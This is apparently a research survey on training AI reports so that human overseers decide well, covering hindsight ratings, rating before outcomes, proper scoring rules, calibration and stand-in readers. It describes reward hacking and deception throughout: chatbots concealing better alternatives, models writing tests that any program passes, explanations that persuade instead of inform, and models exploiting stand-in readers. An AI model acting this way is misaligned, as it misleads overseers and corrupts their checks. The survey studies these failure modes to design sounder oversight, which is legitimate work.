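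The hindsight ratings clearly separate the two chatbots. A rough calculation from the averages and spreads suggests that, if we pick one user of each chatbot at random, the user of the hindsight-trained chatbot will have given the higher immediate rating about 49% of the time and the higher hindsight rating about 71% of the time, counting a tie as half. A reward model could therefore learn something from the hindsight ratings but almost nothing from the immediate ones.

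Immediate ratings correlated with utility among users of the hindsight-trained chatbot (p = 0.0005), but the researchers found no significant correlation among users of the other chatbot (p = 0.47). This fits the idea that training on approval makes approval less informative, because people can recognise good service to some extent until a model learns to imitate its appearance.

The study's conditions favoured hindsight ratings. Buyers learned the truth about a single feature within minutes, from a source they had no reason to doubt. Nobody lost money, so the ratings may differ from those of people who had really bought a dishwasher they didn't want.

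### Outcomes from the AI's own world model

Liang and colleagues claim that rating in hindsight works even if the AI's own world model predicts the outcomes. They argue that the world model's mistakes don't depend on the report, as long as the developer keeps the report out of the world model's prompt. The AI therefore can't earn a higher reward by distorting the predicted outcomes, though it could by distorting a reader's expectations.

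This is correct, but the AI can still exploit the world model's existing mistakes. Suppose the model puts supplier A's chance of delivering on time at 90% when it is really 60%, and correctly puts supplier B's at 80% (these numbers are invented). No wording in the report can change these estimates, but the overseer's simulated results look better when she picks A, so training would favour reports that steer her to the worse supplier. If the AI's reports rely on the same world model, it will sincerely recommend A, and the simulated outcomes will make that recommendation look right.

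The theorem in the paper addresses a narrower problem, which is how far ahead the rater needs to see. If each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, and rewards lie between r_min and r_max, then stopping the simulation after N steps changes the difference between two options by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50, so a long enough simulation makes the effect of the cut-off negligible. The formula does not account for errors in the simulated outcomes.

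Liang and colleagues state further assumptions in an early version of the paper. The rater must accurately judge the rewards she has received so far, her preferences must stay fixed, and the AI's words must not affect how the world responds to her actions. The first two are doubtful for real people. The rater still remembers the conversation when she gives her second rating, so she may give a charming AI some credit even after a poor result. The AI could also predict a worse result than it expects, so that an ordinary result pleasantly surprises her.

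The last row of the shopping results is a direct test of the claim. Utility was 0.12 when the 7-billion-parameter chatbot's own model supplied the outcomes and 0.18 when the larger model did. Both are far better than −0.71, and their margins of error overlap slightly. This is good evidence that the world model doesn't need to be much more capable than the AI in training.

However, these outcomes are easy to predict because the product information usually shows whether a television has 8K resolution. The model only has to read the answer, whereas a world model for a merger or a drug trial would have to forecast it. The larger model also still seems to have played the customer, so the test replaced only one of its two roles.

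### Options that nobody tried

In the human study, people who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating, so they never found out whether any of the products would have suited them. Similarly, an overseer who rejects a sound recommendation often never learns that it was sound.

Collecting ratings after the outcome is known can distort training. Suppose overseers give a report 4.5 after they accept a recommendation that works, 1.5 after they accept one that fails, and 3.5 after they reject one and hear no more about it. The average rating after acceptance is 4.5p + 1.5(1 − p), where p is the chance that the recommendation is right. This exceeds 3.5 only if p is above two thirds. The model would therefore get a higher average rating by talking the overseer out of a recommendation with a 60% chance of being right, even if wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting were equally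 harmful. If overseers gave low enough ratings after rejections, the model could instead gain by talking them into recommendations that are probably wrong. The threshold would depend on how overseers feel about rejections whose consequences they never see.

People who do buy may also not learn that they had a better option. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot told her that the $950 one was the only suitable option, and she bought it, remarking that she had no information about the others. Her utility was 770/950, or 0.81. The dishwasher had adjustable racks, so the simulated outcome gave her no reason to complain.

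The chatbot had left out the best alternative, and a rater who judged only the chosen option could not penalise that omission. Liang and colleagues call this *partial hindsight*, and acknowledge that it may encourage a model to conceal information about the alternatives. They also tried *oracle hindsight*, in which the rater receives the full information, and found that it aligned satisfaction with utility. This is easy to do in a simulated shop, because the features of every product are on file. For most real decisions, someone would have to work out what would have happened if the overseer had chosen differently.

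### Good decisions and good outcomes

A good decision is the best choice given what the person could know at the time. A decision's outcome also depends on chance, so hindsight ratings sometimes reward bad advice that happened to work. The shopping experiments hardly test for this problem, because the product details determined most of the outcomes.

Ordinary luck is not a serious problem if there are enough ratings. Suppose one recommendation succeeds 90% of the time and another 60%, and a rater sees one outcome of each. The worse recommendation looks better in 6% of such comparisons (0.1 × 0.6), the better one looks better in 36%, and the rest are ties. A reward model that learns from thousands of comparisons would rank the two correctly.

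Rare disasters are harder to handle. Suppose an agent recommends deleting old backups, which saves $100 in 99% of cases and causes a $50,000 loss in the other 1%. On average this loses $401. If raters give a 5 when all goes well and a 1 after a disaster, the recommendation gets an average rating of 4.96. A report that advises keeping the backups might get a steady 4. A scale from 1 to 5 can't express how bad the disaster is. A trainer could instead show each rater a range of simulated outcomes with their probabilities, but this works only if the world model includes the disaster.

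Real outcomes may also arrive too late to train on. It can take a year to learn whether a hiring recommendation was good, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. One way to avoid the wait is to use past events. *ReLiveGym* (2026) tests agents on replayed weeks of real events. After each simulated day, one version of the agent receives a record of its past commitments, how they turned out, and figures such as its number of false alarms. This method uses outcomes rather than human ratings, and it stores the lessons in the agent's memory instead of retraining it. Replays are also limited because they include the consequences of the decisions people made, but not of the ones they rejected.

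In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users on real conversations to rate an assistant after every turn. As a reward, these ratings worked about as well as a separate AI judge and cut the computing needed for reinforcement learning by more than half. But ratings given during a conversation come before any consequences, so they are open to the problem Liang and colleagues identified. As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of the hindsight experiments or trained a model on people's ratings of real outcomes.

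### The case for rating before the outcome

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give nearly the opposite advice. They worry about agents that act over several steps and can interfere with the evidence the overseer will later use to judge them. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and passing the tests earned part of the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that almost any program would pass. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on better tests.

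Their solution is to reward each action with an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be, made without seeing what the action led to. The agent then gains nothing by rigging later results. They found that letting approval depend on outcomes could bring the rigging back. Rating in advance also avoids rewarding luck, since the overseer judges the decision on what she could know at the time.

An overseer who rates a decision before its outcome is known may not recognise that it is good. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and saw only after the game that it was brilliant. Raters who judged it during the game would have trained the program not to play it.

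Farquhar and colleagues also concede that their agent still has an incentive to make the overseer expect good results, which is the weakness of foresight value. They say their method does not cure sycophancy, which can happen in a single answer. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on what else the agent controls. If it only writes a report and other people measure the results, hindsight ratings remove an incentive to mislead and add little opportunity to cheat. If the agent recommends a supplier and also compiles the figures on that supplier's performance, an overseer who waits for the results may just be rating another report the agent wrote.

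## Rewarding the reader's decision or forecast

Even a rating given after the outcome records a person's opinion of the help she received. A developer can instead reward a model when the reader decides correctly or forecasts accurately after reading its explanation. In some experiments of this kind, researchers kept a fixed set of explanations and trained a separate program to choose which ones to show each person, so no model learned to write explanations.

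### Choosing explanations in a quiz game

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, used Quizbowl, a trivia game in which each question has four or five clues, ordered from the most obscure to the easiest. The clues appear word by word, and players compete to buzz in first. Each player gets one attempt per question, earning ten points for a correct answer and losing five for a wrong one, so a good player has to judge how sure she is as well as what the answer might be.

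Every player always saw the best guess of an AI partner. The system could also show the AI's top five guesses with their confidence, four similar examples from its training data, highlights on important words in the question or in those examples, and a colour signal for whether to buzz or wait. Some of these aids only make sense together, which left 20 possible combinations.

Choosing among them is a *contextual bandit* problem. A bandit algorithm picks one option, receives the reward for that option only, and must balance trying uncertain options against reusing those that have worked. "Contextual" means the choice can depend on the situation, which here included the AI's confidence, the player's record so far and the text of the question.

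The reward was *expected wins*, which estimates how likely an answer is to beat an opponent's. A correct answer scored 0.3 if given halfway through the question and 0.05 if given at the end. Players did not rate the explanations.

Twenty crowdworkers answered 60 questions each, and 20 experienced players competed in a live tournament of 144 new questions. Both groups did better with the adaptive choice than with every aid at once, a random selection or the buzz signal alone. Experts with the adaptive choice also beat the AI playing by itself, and their lead over experts who saw every aid grew during the tournament. Crowdworkers did far worse than the AI without explanations and about as well as the AI with the adaptive choice, but only slightly better than crowdworkers who saw every aid. The 20 crowdworkers were spread over five versions of the game, so only about four people used each, and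 one strong player could have changed the ranking.

The algorithm's choices also changed over time. For roughly the first 60 questions of the tournament, it mostly showed experts the list of alternative guesses. After that, it favoured highlighting in the question, followed by the similar examples. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest the list was easier to interpret at first and players needed practice to use the other aids. A trainer who measured only new readers' decisions would have concluded that the list was best.

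They also warn that these explanations are not guaranteed to be reliable and could just as well be called persuasion or even deception. Their reward counted only whether the player won, so a deceptive explanation could earn as much as a reliable one.

### Accuracy now or learning for later

An overseer who reads hundreds of reports might benefit more from becoming a better judge than from getting today's decision right. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) compared these two goals in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Participants read about a fictitious person's health, goals and preferences, then chose the better of two sets of exercises for that person. A kinesiology expert had determined the right answers. A simulated AI, right about three quarters of the time, could give a recommendation with an explanation,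 an explanation alone, help on request, or nothing.

The researchers first recorded how 142 people did when they received these kinds of help at random. They then applied Q-learning, a method that estimates how valuable each action is in each situation, to the recorded data. It repeatedly applies the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of giving help a in situation s, r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the kinds of help available there, α sets the size of each correction and γ sets the weight of later rewards. The reward was

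r = (1 − λ)p + λd,

where p is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly, and d is 1 if she later answers a test question on the same concept correctly without help. With λ = 0 and γ = 0, the method finds the help that most improves the current answer. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, it finds the help that teaches most.

They tested the resulting rules on 316 new people and then on another 964. In both experiments, help chosen for accuracy led to more correct decisions than always giving a recommendation with an explanation. In the larger experiment, it also led to more correct decisions than always giving an explanation alone or choosing the help at random. Some groups also did better than the AI. In the larger experiment, for example, people who said they were less inclined towards effortful thinking got 77% of the answers right with this help, while the AI got 73%.

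Learning was harder to improve. In the smaller experiment, people less inclined towards effortful thinking learned more when the system chose its help to improve their learning rather than their accuracy (p = 0.02), but other people did not. In the larger experiment, there was no significant difference for either group. Buçinca and colleagues point out that the larger experiment gave people fewer questions to learn from. They also suspect that the explanations limited learning because they gave facts about exercises without discussing the trade-offs between exercises.

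The accuracy result is seriously limited because one of the five variables describing each situation was whether the AI's recommendation was correct. When the recommendation was wrong, the rule trained for accuracy often withheld it, or offered it only on request to people who rarely asked. This prevents overreliance, but a developer who knew which recommendations were wrong would correct them. The researchers call this simplification unrealistic and intend the variable to represent the AI's uncertainty about its answer. A real estimate of uncertainty would sometimes be wrong, so the gain in accuracy would probably be smaller.

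Helping people make correct decisions now can also conflict with helping them learn. In the larger experiment, people less inclined towards effortful thinking learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but they also accepted more of the AI's mistakes (p = 0.04 for both). A trainer who considered only their immediate decisions would have rejected explanations alone, even though these people learned more from them.

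### A reward for agreement

*Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations* (Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) presents Ardent, a method that also chooses among ready-made explanations. The person first says what she intends to do, and the AI proposes an action. If she is not convinced, she can ask for explanations one at a time before making her final decision. Ardent learns which types of explanation change her mind and shows those first.

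The paper describes the goal as better performance, but the formal objective is to maximise how often the person's final action matches the AI's proposal. This objective does not include the correct answer, so it rewards acceptance, as a developer could by rewarding an AI whenever an overseer approves its recommendation.

Even so, it improved decisions in the one test with real people. Thirty-two volunteers identified objects in 70 small, blurry photographs, chosen because people and AI systems tend to get them wrong.

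| Who decided | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 50.0% |
| People alone | 72.5% |
| People with the explanation they said they preferred | 75.7% |
| People with explanations in random order | 76.1% |
| People with explanations chosen by Ardent | 83.4% |

The AI was right on only half the photographs, so at least 33.4 points of the Ardent group's 83.4% must come from the half on which the AI was wrong. The group therefore rejected at least two thirds of the AI's wrong proposals. Chan and colleagues had hoped for this because they expected explanations of wrong answers to look nonsensical. They also restricted the system to established explanation methods, such as showing similar photographs, to reduce the risk of manipulation.

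But this protection came from the people and the explanations, and the objective didn't reward the system for it. If Ardent had achieved its objective perfectly, everyone would have accepted every proposal and scored 50%, far worse than people working alone.

The paper's simulation has the same weakness. The simulated clinician is right about 90% of one group of patients, and nothing can change her mind about them. She guesses about a second group, for whom the AI is right 90% of the time. Ardent can therefore persuade her only about the second group, where persuasion helps. If it could also persuade her about the first group, where the AI is right half the time, the same objective would push her accuracy there from 90% towards 50%.

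The photograph result is still useful evidence about preferences, because people did better with the explanations that changed their minds than with the type they had picked as their favourite. Each group had about ten people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Scoring a forecast

All three systems chose from a short list of options, which limits how far they can mislead people. A model that writes its own explanations has far more freedom, so the details of the reward matter more. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write paragraphs that let readers make accurate forecasts.

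In their setup, a user asks for a text z on some subject, such as a clinical note about a patient. Later she faces a question x, such as what illness the patient has, whose true answer is y. The *reader function* f(x, z) gives the probabilities she assigns to the possible answers after reading the text. If she puts 80% on condition B and 20% on condition A, and B turns out to be right, then f(x, z)_y, the probability that she gave to the true answer, is 0.8. The reward is the natural logarithm of that probability:

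reward = log f(x, z)_y.

This is zero if she was certain of the truth and falls without limit as the probability she gave it approaches zero.

The logarithm is a *proper scoring rule*. Let p be the true distribution of answers, let p̂ be any other forecast, and let R be the score. The rule is proper if

E[ R(p, y) ] ≥ E[ R(p̂, y) ],

where the average is over answers drawn from p. In words, no forecast has a higher expected score than the true probabilities. The rule is *strictly* proper if every other forecast scores lower on average, which holds for the logarithm.

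Suppose a report makes a kind of claim that is true 60% of the time. If it leads the reader to believe such claims with 90% confidence, the average score is

0.6 × log 0.9 + 0.4 × log 0.1 ≈ −0.98.

If it leads her to 60% confidence, the average is

0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.4 × log 0.4 ≈ −0.67.

The next table adds other levels of confidence and a second strictly proper rule, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower Brier scores are better. The last column shows how often she would be right if she only had to say whether the claim was true.

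| Reader's confidence | Log score if true | Log score if false | Average log score | Average Brier score | Right-or-wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.67 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 75% | −0.29 | −1.39 | −0.73 | 0.26 | 60% |
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.98 | 0.33 | 60% |
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.85 | 0.39 | 60% |

Once the reader leans towards believing the claim, the right-or-wrong score stays at 60% however sure she becomes. Training on this score therefore doesn't reward a model for admitting doubt, or discourage confident writing if that helps the model in some other way. Under the log score, by contrast, making the reader 90% sure is worse than leaving her at 50%, where she was before reading.

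A decision reward can also penalize false confidence, but only when that confidence changes the decision. If the penalty for a wrong acceptance is ten times that for a wrong rejection, as in the earlier example of reports A and B, the overseer should accept only above about 91% confidence. At 60% or 90% she rejects the recommendation, and the reward is the same. At 99% she accepts it, and her average penalty rises from 0.6 to 4. The threshold would differ for an overseer with different penalties. A developer who doesn't know which decisions readers will face can avoid choosing a threshold by scoring the forecast, since an accurate probability is useful at any threshold.

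Band and colleagues make roughly this argument. They would like to reward the results of real decisions, but a developer would have to trace how each user acted on what she learned from a text, and then measure how it turned out. They therefore aim for *calibration*, which means that 70% of the things a reader believes with 70% confidence turn out to be true. They cite a proof that someone with calibrated forecasts can correctly estimate the average loss from any rule for acting on them. She can then pick the action with the lowest expected loss without being misled by overconfidence.

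Calibration alone isn't enough, however. If 60% of claims are true, a report that called every claim 60% likely would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the reader tell true claims from false ones. The log score rewards reports that do help with this. Suppose half the claims have a 90% chance of being true and the other half have a 30% chance. Calling every claim 60% likely scores −0.67 on average, while giving each half its own probability scores −0.47. In signal detection terms, the extra reward is for increasing the overseer's sensitivity, not just for shifting her criterion.

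### Training the text in two stages

Reinforcement learning can't reward expressions of doubt that a model never produces, so Band and colleagues began with a stage called *summary distillation*. They had Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, write eight one-paragraph answers to each request. Another model, Claude 2, merged these into one paragraph that stated a confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. For example, if 90% of the answers named one band and 5% named another, the summary would give the two bands roughly those chances. They then trained Llama 2 to imitate such summaries on a set of 10,000 requests, so that it could express its own uncertainty in a single answer.

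The next stage was reinforcement learning on the log score. The training questions came from TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions with known answers. Claude 2 rewrote each question as a request for a paragraph on the subject. Llama 2 wrote the paragraph, and a stand-in reader made a forecast from it. The reward depended on the forecast's probability for the true answer.

The stand-in reader consisted of two smaller programs. One listed the possible answers mentioned in the paragraph, and the other gave each a probability. Because the second program scored answers one at a time, the probabilities could add up to more than 100%, and the writing model could have raised its score by making several rival answers look nearly certain. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the score proportional to the gap between the total and 100%, and proved that the score remains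 strictly proper if the penalty is large enough. They also set a floor of 0.0001 on the probability of the true answer so that a single bad forecast could not produce an infinite loss. As in ordinary RLHF, a further penalty kept the writing model close to its starting point.

In one published example, the model must identify a classic novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel at sea. A model trained only to include correct facts states outright that it is *Treasure Island*. The model trained on forecasts gives *Treasure Island* a 75% probability, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *Tom Sawyer* 5% and something else 5%. The confident answer is right and would score higher on this question. Over many questions, however, the model that writes such answers would score lower, because it is wrong more than a third of the time and states its wrong answers just as confidently. The hedged paragraph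 also names alternatives, which the reward encourages whenever the leading answer might be wrong.

### What readers learned from the paragraphs

To measure calibration error, Band and colleagues grouped forecasts with similar confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. An error of 0.10 means confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average. The comparison model was trained on the same trivia questions and rewarded for stating the correct answer. Each cell of this table gives the calibration error, with accuracy in brackets.

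| Test | Rewarded for correct answers | After summary distillation | After training on forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, simulated readers | 0.367 (63%) | 0.166 (61%) | 0.108 (65%) |
| Trivia, human readers | 0.404 (60%) | 0.163 (57%) | 0.116 (60%) |
| Jeopardy questions, simulated readers | 0.359 (64%) | 0.162 (62%) | 0.088 (66%) |
| Science exams, simulated readers | 0.439 (56%) | 0.313 (55%) | 0.213 (57%) |
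| Biomedical questions, simulated readers | 0.620 (38%) | 0.389 (39%) | 0.342 (39%) |
| Biographies, claims checked automatically | 0.601 (40%) | 0.301 (44%) | 0.266 (47%) |

Training on forecasts greatly reduced calibration error without making the answers less accurate. Most of the improvement over the comparison model came from expressing any uncertainty. Readers took that model's flat statements as certain, so its calibration error equals its error rate. The last two columns show the effect of adding reinforcement learning on the log score. With human readers, it reduced calibration error from 0.163 to 0.116, although the margins of error overlap slightly.

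When the researchers asked GPT-4, a much stronger model, to state its uncertainty on trivia, its calibration error was 0.212, about twice that of the small trained model. But GPT-4 gave the right answer 78% of the time, compared with 65% for the small model, so a user who needed the right answer might still prefer GPT-4.

The human test measured only whether people could extract the right probability from a paragraph. Crowdworkers read paragraphs on about 1,000 trivia questions, with the true answers in front of them and instructions to take the text literally and ignore what they already knew. They reported how much confidence each paragraph expressed in its leading answer and whether that answer was correct. They did not have to decide anything, and an overseer with her own opinions might not adopt the probability she reads. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, for instance, wording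 that matched the model's confidence did not make readers' own answers more accurate.

The reward also calibrates a particular reader's forecasts, which does not necessarily make the text honest. Imagine an overseer who distrusts AI and moves every stated probability halfway towards 50%, so that she reads "90%" as 70%. For a claim that is true 70% of the time, a model trained on her forecasts would get the best score by writing "90%". A colleague who takes the same report at face value would be badly overconfident. Band and colleagues define calibration relative to a given reader and suggest that future models could adapt vague phrases such as "fairly sure" to the people who read them. A report that goes to several people would be safer if its stated probabilities also had to be calibrated.

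### Rewarding correct decisions directly

Few researchers appear to have trained explanations directly on people's decisions. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method called HD-RL that comes close. A simulator predicts how people will decide after reading an explanation. If q is its predicted probability that they decide correctly, the explanation earns

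1 + log q.

The stated goal is to raise human accuracy, so the natural reward would be q itself. q and its logarithm rank explanations of a single case in the same order, except where a limit on extreme values applies. The paper notes that the logarithm penalises explanations with a low q more heavily, and recommends comparing the two rewards in future work.

The difference matters when the model writing the explanations has too little information to determine which answer is right. Suppose its information gives option A a 60% chance of being right and option B a 40% chance. An explanation that persuades 90% of readers to choose A leads to 58% correct decisions on average, and one that persuades 60% leads to 52%. A reward of q is therefore higher for the more persuasive explanation, and would be highest if everyone chose A. The logarithmic reward averages 0.02 for the more persuasive explanation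 and 0.33 for the other, so it favours leaving readers divided.

The arithmetic is the same as in the example of the 60% claim, but here 60% is the share of readers who choose A, not one person's degree of belief. Matching that belief to the facts made her better informed, but splitting readers 60 to 40 lowers the number of correct decisions and may leave each reader no better informed. The split could still be useful if disagreement between two overseers triggers a closer check. Otherwise, a developer who wants both accurate decisions and honest reports of doubt would do better to ask readers for a decision and a probability, and to score them separately.

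### Where the correct answers come from

Rewarding a correct decision or forecast always requires someone to supply the right answer. A proper scoring rule makes this slightly easier, because that person only has to find out whether a claim was true, not whether it had a 60% chance of being true. Averaged over many claims, the forecasts that score best are those that match the actual probabilities.

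**Benchmarks** are the easiest source of known answers. Quizbowl, TriviaQA and the photographs in the Ardent study all came with them. Band and colleagues turned each question into a request for a paragraph, so a developer can use almost any set of questions and answers to train a model that writes reports. They used 40,000 questions for the reinforcement stage alone. But people write benchmark questions to have short, undisputed answers, while an overseer may have to decide whether a migration plan is too risky. Band and colleagues acknowledge that trivia is only a substitute for the questions people face when making decisions, and they recommend building a more representative collection.

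**Later outcomes** come from the decisions themselves. Like hindsight ratings, they can be slow to arrive, and they are usually missing when the overseer rejects a recommendation. If a developer scores only accepted recommendations, the training data will contain few of the cases that looked bad to overseers, including those that would have gone well. Where the stakes are low, the developer could fill this gap by carrying out a small random share of the rejected recommendations. That would not be acceptable for deleting a database, although the developer might be able to use a test copy.

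**Slower expert review** fits oversight best, because experts can assess both the recommendation and the alternatives before anyone acts. The reviewers were the kinesiology expert in the exercise experiments, specialists for the biomedical questions, and readers without a time limit in the study by Wen and colleagues. They can judge whether a decision was sensible given the available evidence, so the developer need not reward a decision that turned out well only by luck. However, their time is expensive, and they should judge each case without first reading the AI's report. Otherwise a persuasive report could influence both the overseer's decision and the answer the developer uses to score it.

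Experts also make mistakes. If they give the wrong verdict at random in 10% of cases, they will judge a claim that is certainly true to be true only 90% of the time, and training with the log score will produce reports that express 90% confidence in it. This excess caution is a fairly mild fault. But if the experts always make the same mistake about one kind of case, the model will be rewarded for convincing overseers of that mistake and will learn to do so.

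### Decisions nobody can check

Oversight matters most where no one can easily check the answer, so a developer would have to train on decisions with known answers and hope that the habits carry over. The best evidence that they do comes from Band and colleagues, who trained a model only on TriviaQA and found that it was better calibrated than the comparison model on science exams, biomedical questions and biographies. Writing a biography also differs from the training task, because a biography contains many separate claims and doesn't answer a single question.

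But calibration got worse as the subject moved away from trivia. Calibration error was 0.108 on the original kind of question, 0.213 on science exams and 0.342 on biomedical questions, while accuracy fell from 65% to 57% and then to 39%. If the errors were all in the direction of too much confidence, average confidence equals accuracy plus calibration error, or roughly 75% on trivia, 78% on science exams and 73% on biomedical questions. The model would then have kept expressing about as much doubt as it was trained to express on trivia, even on subjects where it was wrong much more often. An overseer who had learned to trust its percentages on familiar subjects would be misled on unfamiliar ones.

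All of these tests used questions with known answers. Nobody can directly measure whether forecasts are accurate on questions whose answers remain unknown. A developer could approximate that measurement by training on cases that a generalist can check in minutes and testing on cases that take a panel of specialists weeks to check. A good result would be encouraging, but the model might still do worse on decisions that the specialists could not settle.

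The methods that choose among ready-made explanations provide even less evidence. Feng and Boyd-Graber tested theirs only on Quizbowl. Buçinca and colleagues tested their rules on the same kind of exercise question, with the same four concepts, as in the training data.

Some decisions are hard to check because they depend on several facts and on what the overseer values. If an agent recommends one supplier over another, the right choice may depend on how much a month's delay matters to the company, and there is no answer key for that. But the company can later find out whether the chosen supplier delivered by March and what the final price was. A developer could score the overseer's forecasts on points like these and let her decide how to weigh them. The reward then depends on which questions the developer asks. If they all concern the recommended supplier, the agent can get the full reward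 for a report that leaves out the other one.

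## Replacing the human reader with a model during training

Scoring decisions or forecasts takes many readers. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a language model for reasoning that helps a reader predict its answers. In one version of the training, the model wrote 16 samples of its reasoning for each of 1,000 questions, in up to six rounds, so the reader had to assess up to 96,000 texts. At three minutes per text, people would need up to 4,800 hours, about 32 times as long as the entire human evaluation by Wen and colleagues.

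Developers can't easily reuse people either. If someone reads two reports on the same case, her decision after the second reflects both, so a clean comparison of 16 reports takes 16 people. Training would also have to pause until they answered, because reinforcement learning needs scores for the model's current reports.

Developers use a *stand-in reader*, a language model in place of the human reader. Band and colleagues used one to turn paragraphs into forecasts, and Liang and colleagues used one to play the shopper. A developer can prompt an existing model to play the reader, or train one on recorded human decisions, much as RLHF trains a reward model on recorded ratings. Either way, the writing model learns to help the stand-in, and people benefit only to the extent that they react to reports as the stand-in does.

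### What a stand-in must imitate

Training compares reports on the same case and shifts the model that writes them towards the ones that score higher. A stand-in reader therefore doesn't have to be as accurate as a person, but changes to the report must affect its decisions the way they affect a person's. The table gives invented figures for the share of correct decisions.

| Reader | Recommendation only | One-sided report | Report that names the best alternative |
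|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 72% | 85% |
| Stand-in 1 | 93% | 93% | 94% |
| Stand-in 2 | 70% | 84% | 76% |
| Stand-in 3 | 55% | 57% | 70% |

Stand-in 3 makes the most mistakes, but it is the best of the three for training because each report helps it exactly as much as it helps people. Stand-in 1 hardly reacts to the reports, so its decisions would teach the report-writing model almost nothing. Stand-in 2 is as accurate as people before it reads anything, but it would teach the model to write one-sided reports. The size of a stand-in's reaction matters as well as its direction, because one model writes all the reports and training balances gains on some cases against losses on others.

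The stand-in must also react for the same reasons as people do. Suppose that people and the stand-in both reject a recommendation more often when the report mentions an expired safety certificate. People are reacting to the certificate, but the stand-in is reacting to the word "however", which usually comes just before it. The two would agree on existing reports, but once training started, the model could earn the reward with "however" alone. A developer can look for this by editing reports, for instance by deleting the mention of the certificate but keeping "however", and checking whether people and the stand-in still respond alike.

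### Stand-ins that solve the case themselves

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues give evidence that language models can behave like Stand-in 1. They studied *simulatability*, which is how well a reader can predict a model's behaviour from its explanations. The stand-in had to predict the output of small text classifiers, which did tasks such as matching biographies to professions or labelling the emotion in a comment. It saw 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with explanations, and then predicted the classifier's labels for 20 new texts. The explanations were either concepts that the classifier associated with each label, the words that most influenced a prediction, or a rationale in ordinary prose.

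The classifier had mislabelled half of the texts, so a stand-in that always gave the true label would score 50% at predicting the classifier's labels. On several datasets, stand-ins scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the label names, without seeing any examples, predictions or explanations. To reach 70%, a stand-in has to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Presumably the texts that misled the classifier were ambiguous and misled the stand-ins in the same way.

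With three of the four stand-ins, explanations raised the scores only slightly. These three also agreed with one another on about 85% of their predictions. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed a different pattern and matched the classifiers less well overall. The content of the explanations seemed to matter little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method listed words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist", while another listed "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for it. The average score was 71.2% with both methods. Telling the stand-in to reproduce the classifier's output even when it disagreed generally lowered the scores.

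Poché and colleagues conclude that the stand-ins probably solved most of the task from what they already knew, though this doesn't prove the explanations went unused. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where prior knowledge is less useful. The stand-ins had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. A larger model might read explanations more carefully, but it could also solve more cases without them, so using one might not reduce the problem.

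### Explanations that give the answer away

An obvious remedy is to hide the names of the labels. In an earlier method that Poché and colleagues replicated, the stand-in is given the labels "Class_1" and "Class_2" instead of "surgeon" and "dentist", and must infer which is which from the examples and explanations. This stops it from solving the task directly but creates a new shortcut. Poché and colleagues wrote a dummy explanation that only attached the word "surgeon" to the hidden surgeon class. It scored higher than every real method, even though it contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

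A report to an overseer always contains an answer, its recommendation. If the model standing in for the overseer follows that recommendation, it will decide correctly whenever the recommendation is right, whatever reasons the report gives. The right baseline is therefore the recommendation alone, and only an improvement over that baseline is due to the explanation.

A leak can also be a verdict on the recommendation, such as "this has been thoroughly checked and is certainly safe". If the model writes that sentence mostly when it is true, the stand-in will learn to rely on it and decide well. But the overseer can't check the sentence, so it helps her only while the model is honest. A developer can see how much of the reward comes from such sentences by deleting the evidence, keeping the verdict and scoring the report again.

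Poché and colleagues recommend several controls, which carry over to training on decisions:

- Include many cases that the model got wrong.
- Add a dummy explanation that only leaks the answer, and distrust any measure on which it wins.
- Use several stand-ins, preferably strong ones, and report their results separately.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that the stand-in can't solve from memory.
- Repeat the test often enough to report the size of the effect as well as its significance.

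### The gain over no explanation

The most basic control is to have the stand-in decide once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the result as

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The division adjusts for the room left to improve, so a rise from 70% to 80% and a rise from 90% to 93.3% both give a gain of one third. Zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative number means it misled.

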